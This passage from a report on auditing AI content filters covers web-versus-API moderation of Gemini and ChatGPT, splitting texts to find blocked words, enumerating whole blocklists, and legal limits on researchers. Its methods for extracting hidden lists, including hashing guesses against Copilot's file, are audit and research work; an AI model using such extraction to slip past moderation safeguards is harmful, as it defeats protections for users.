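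A gap in these rates shows that the filter makes more mistakes about one group's texts, but not why. To find the cause, the auditor can repeatedly halve each wrongly blocked text until only the trigger is left. If 30 of 43 wrongful blocks come from "ass", the vendor can reconsider that entry.

### The same model on the web and through software

People can use a model such as Gemini through a web page or through a programming interface, which lets a developer's software send requests directly. A company may apply different filters to each, so an auditor who tests only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the web page and the programming interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT running GPT-5.

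The researchers wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as crime. They submitted each one to both products through both interfaces during a week in October 2025. They pasted the text into the web versions by hand because the sites blocked their automated browser.

Two of the researchers then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or evasive. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, did the same. The table shows for how many of the 100 statements each judge saw a difference.

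| Judge | Gemini, web more moderated | Gemini, programming interface more moderated | ChatGPT, web more moderated | ChatGPT, programming interface more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. Every row of the table supports this, but most of the gaps are small. A fair coin tossed 27 times would split at least as unevenly as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about 12 percent of the time, and the researchers' own counts of 6 to 4 and 3 to 1 are even weaker evidence. Only Claude's figures are clearly too lopsided to be chance, and Claude's judgments of ChatGPT's answers matched the researchers' only 14 percent of the time.

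The team also ran a trained classifier that labelled each answer separately. It marked 86 percent of ChatGPT's web answers as moderated, compared with 26 percent of those from its programming interface. For Gemini, the share was lower on the web, at 78 percent, than through the programming interface, at 89 percent.

Any differences between the web and programming interfaces may not come from filters. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the web, while Gemini's were shorter there, so the companies probably use different settings or hidden instructions for each interface. The researchers also collected only one answer per statement from each interface. Because language models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, nobody can tell how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

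The study did not test blocklists, and it included no harmless statements, which a study of wrongful blocks would need. An auditor could adapt the design by sending acceptable texts through both interfaces several times and counting only explicit blocks, such as Gemini's BLOCKLIST code. Nobody would then have to judge whether an answer was evasive. The filters may still interfere, though. Lipphardt and colleagues had wanted to use Gemini as a third judge, but it blocked every request to compare the answers.

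### What the tests cannot find

A black-box test can show that a filter blocks a particular word, but it can never show that an auditor has found every blocked word. Suppose a school tests 300 words chosen at random from its syllabus and the filter blocks none. The school can be 95 percent confident that the filter blocks fewer than 1 percent of the words in the syllabus. If the syllabus has 5,000 different words, the filter could still block nearly 50 of them.

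An auditor could test an entire dictionary by packing 100,000 words into 1,000 texts of 100 words each. If 400 of the words were listed and scattered at random, about 330 texts would be blocked. Repeatedly splitting those texts in half and retesting them would find the listed words in roughly 3,200 further tests. At one test a second, the whole search would take a little over an hour. An abuser could do the same, which further weakens the case for keeping ordinary swear words secret.

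But a dictionary leaves out phrases and much of the slang and dialect that matters most here. The same 100,000 words form 10 billion two-word sequences. Testing them all would take about four months, even with 99 sequences in every text and ten texts a second. Testing all three-word sequences at that rate would take about 32,000 years. A list that uses regular expressions may also match strings that nobody would think to try.

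Results also go out of date, because a managed list can change without a new version number. Hartmann and colleagues compared what five services disclosed and found that only OpenAI and Google gave a date for the model behind the filter, and only Amazon gave the model's type. Several had a version number for the programming interface, but that covers only how to send a request.

An auditor can watch for changes to the list by sending the same texts every month, but this reveals changes only to the words in those texts. If a vendor deletes 1 percent of its entries and the auditor is monitoring 50 listed words, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the 50 is deleted. New entries are harder to catch, because almost any word could be added.

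If auditors publish all their test texts, a vendor could correct just those words and leave similar ones alone, which would make the filter look much better in the next audit than it is. Auditors should therefore keep some of their texts private.

### Reading the list itself

Many of these problems would disappear if outsiders could read the file, but in the United States copyright law may stop them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits getting around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular kinds of work from this ban.

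One of the first two exemptions to the ban on circumventing copyright protection systems covered lists of websites blocked by filtering software. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000), it ran from October 2000 to October 2003. The Librarian of Congress renewed it in 2003 but excluded lists used by security software and spam filters.

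The exemption lapsed in November 2006. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) explains that supporters must prove their case anew each time. They had relied on evidence from three years earlier and made "no attempt to make any factual showing whatsoever". Nothing indicated that anyone had used the exemption since 2003.

In the same decision, two Princeton researchers obtained an exemption for investigating the copy protection on some Sony BMG music CDs by showing that it had created security holes on perhaps half a million computer networks. The supporters of the filtering exemption relied on a principle and an old record, and a current count of health sites wrongly blocked in schools might have served them better.

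Even if the Librarian restored the lapsed exemption unchanged, it would be of limited use today because it covered lists of "Internet locations", not lists of words.

### Edelman's lawsuit

Benjamin Edelman, a researcher at Harvard, tried to get a court's permission before reading a list. He wanted to decrypt the list of blocked sites in N2H2's filter, which many schools and libraries used, check it for errors, and publish it. He also planned to distribute the decryption software.

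N2H2's licence barred customers from trying to access the list, according to the ACLU, which represented Edelman in his suit against the company. Edelman (2003) explained in *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc* that he feared claims under the licence, copyright law and trade secrets law. The exemption in force when he sued in 2002 covered only bypassing the list's technical protection. It could not protect him from a breach-of-contract claim or permit him to distribute the tool.

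N2H2 said in a financial filing that it would "assert all of our legal rights against Edelman" if he violated its agreement, The Harvard Crimson (2002) reported. In *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc* (2003), Judge Richard Stearns of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts took such statements to mean only that the company would defend itself in court. He dismissed the case in April 2003 because Edelman had not yet done anything N2H2 could sue over, so any harm to him was hypothetical.

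The court therefore never decided whether a researcher may read a hidden list, but Stearns saw no constitutional interest that outweighed N2H2's right to protect its property from what he called "an invasive and destructive trespass". To get a ruling on that question, Edelman would have had to break the licence first and risk losing.

The alternative to reading a list was testing it from the outside. Edelman told The Harvard Crimson that one such effort had taken "12 months of computer time" on several machines at once, and called it "preposterously inefficient".

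### Copyright and AI research

Researchers later asked for a new exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased output. They argued that bias in generative AI could worsen existing inequalities of race, gender and ethnicity, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations in October 2024.

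Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but thought that copyright law was not the obstacle to it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the finding that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms". Companies can close a researcher's account or forbid certain tests in their terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop them from doing either.

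Some supporters of the research were fairly pleased with the decision. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that the usual techniques do not violate section 1201, and it took the decision as that confirmation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the Office on exemptions, agreed with the Librarian that section 1201 was "ill-suited" to settling basic policy questions about new technology.

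This reasoning is convincing for a filter that runs on the vendor's computers, because someone who sends Bedrock a sentence and records the answer hasn't broken a lock. It is less reassuring when the list is stored encrypted on the researcher's own machine, as N2H2's was. Copilot's list falls in between, since its readers hashed guesses and compared them with the file. It is unclear whether a court would treat hashing as a lock.

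The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions. The Office has sorted the remaining requests into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and the new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office's overview identifies a class on repairs but does not mention AI research or filter lists. Petitions closed in August, so if nobody asked for an exemption for hidden lists, one probably could not begin before October 2030.

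### Fake accounts and terms of service

A black-box audit often involves breaking a website's rules, for example by opening accounts under invented names. A group of American researchers wanted to do this to find out whether job sites' algorithms discriminated. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and challenged it in court.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), federal judge John Bates in Washington ruled that the researchers' planned violations of websites' terms of service would not be crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer needed a ruling on whether the Constitution protected them.

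Shukla's team posted hateful messages on Twitch in violation of its terms and cited this case as protecting such research. That overstates the ruling, which interpreted one criminal law and doesn't bind other courts. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or ban the accounts, as Twitch repeatedly did.

Still, the team's precautions are worth copying. They kept the abuse in private channels, where no stranger saw it, and sent Twitch the findings before publishing them. These steps give a company less reason to object, though it still might.

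A deployer can test a list more easily. For example, the landlord whose chatbot blocked a tenant can send test messages through its own account without impersonating anyone. It should still check whether its contract forbids reverse engineering or publishing the results.

### What European researchers can request

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers in Europe request data instead of inferring it. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe.

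Researchers in the EU can request data from platforms by applying to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the request to the platform. The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, including risks to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, or assess what platforms do about them. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests in July 2025, and they took effect that October. The rules include data about content moderation systems as an example of what researchers may request.

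A researcher could therefore ask Meta for its Arabic slur list, or for its error rates by language, which Meta had not given the Oversight Board by June 2026. The request would have to concern risks within the EU, so it would suit a study of Arabic speakers in Germany better than one of Kenyan politics. Meta would have 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request if answering would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk. Meta would have to propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator would decide.

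None of this applies to a company that only sells filters, because article 40 puts the duty on the platform. A platform that rents a managed list can also object that it has no access to the data. Any Bedrock customer asked for the profanity list could truthfully say this, though it could supply its own traces. The cookery forum in Valencia is far too small for the article to apply.

Article 40 also entitles researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, to publicly accessible data from these large platforms. They could use it to collect acceptable posts in different dialects for an audit. But these posts are only the ones the platform's filter let through, so testing that same filter on them would underestimate its mistakes. The collection would also lack posts that their writers deleted or were afraid to send.

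### What a vendor could supply

The easiest improvement would be for the vendor to run its whole list, together with the matching rules, through a hash function and return the resulting number with every verdict. The number would change whenever an entry did. Outsiders couldn't use it to test guesses one word at a time, as they did with Copilot, because they would have to guess the entire list at once.

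An auditor could tell from a fingerprint that results had expired, but could repeat the test only if the old list were still available. The vendor could keep past versions available for testing for a year or two, without using them on live messages. A second team could then check the first team's results even after the vendor had corrected the errors.

Each verdict should also identify which part of the system made the decision. If it included the label "list" or "classifier", along with the matched text and the matching rule, auditors wouldn't need 59 sentences to make an educated guess. For criminals' code words, the vendor could return only the label "list".

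Researchers need permission as well as data. A vendor could offer test accounts that its fraud checks don't ban, and promise in its terms not to sue people who publish what they find, as long as they follow stated precautions.

The vendor could run a public set of acceptable texts through every new version of the list and publish the false-positive rate for each dialect, along with the number of texts tested. An outside body should keep a second, private set so that the vendor can't improve its score by exempting only the published sentences. If each version were archived and identified by a fingerprint, a team in Lagos could test Nigerian English on the same list that a team in Atlanta had tested with African American English the year before.
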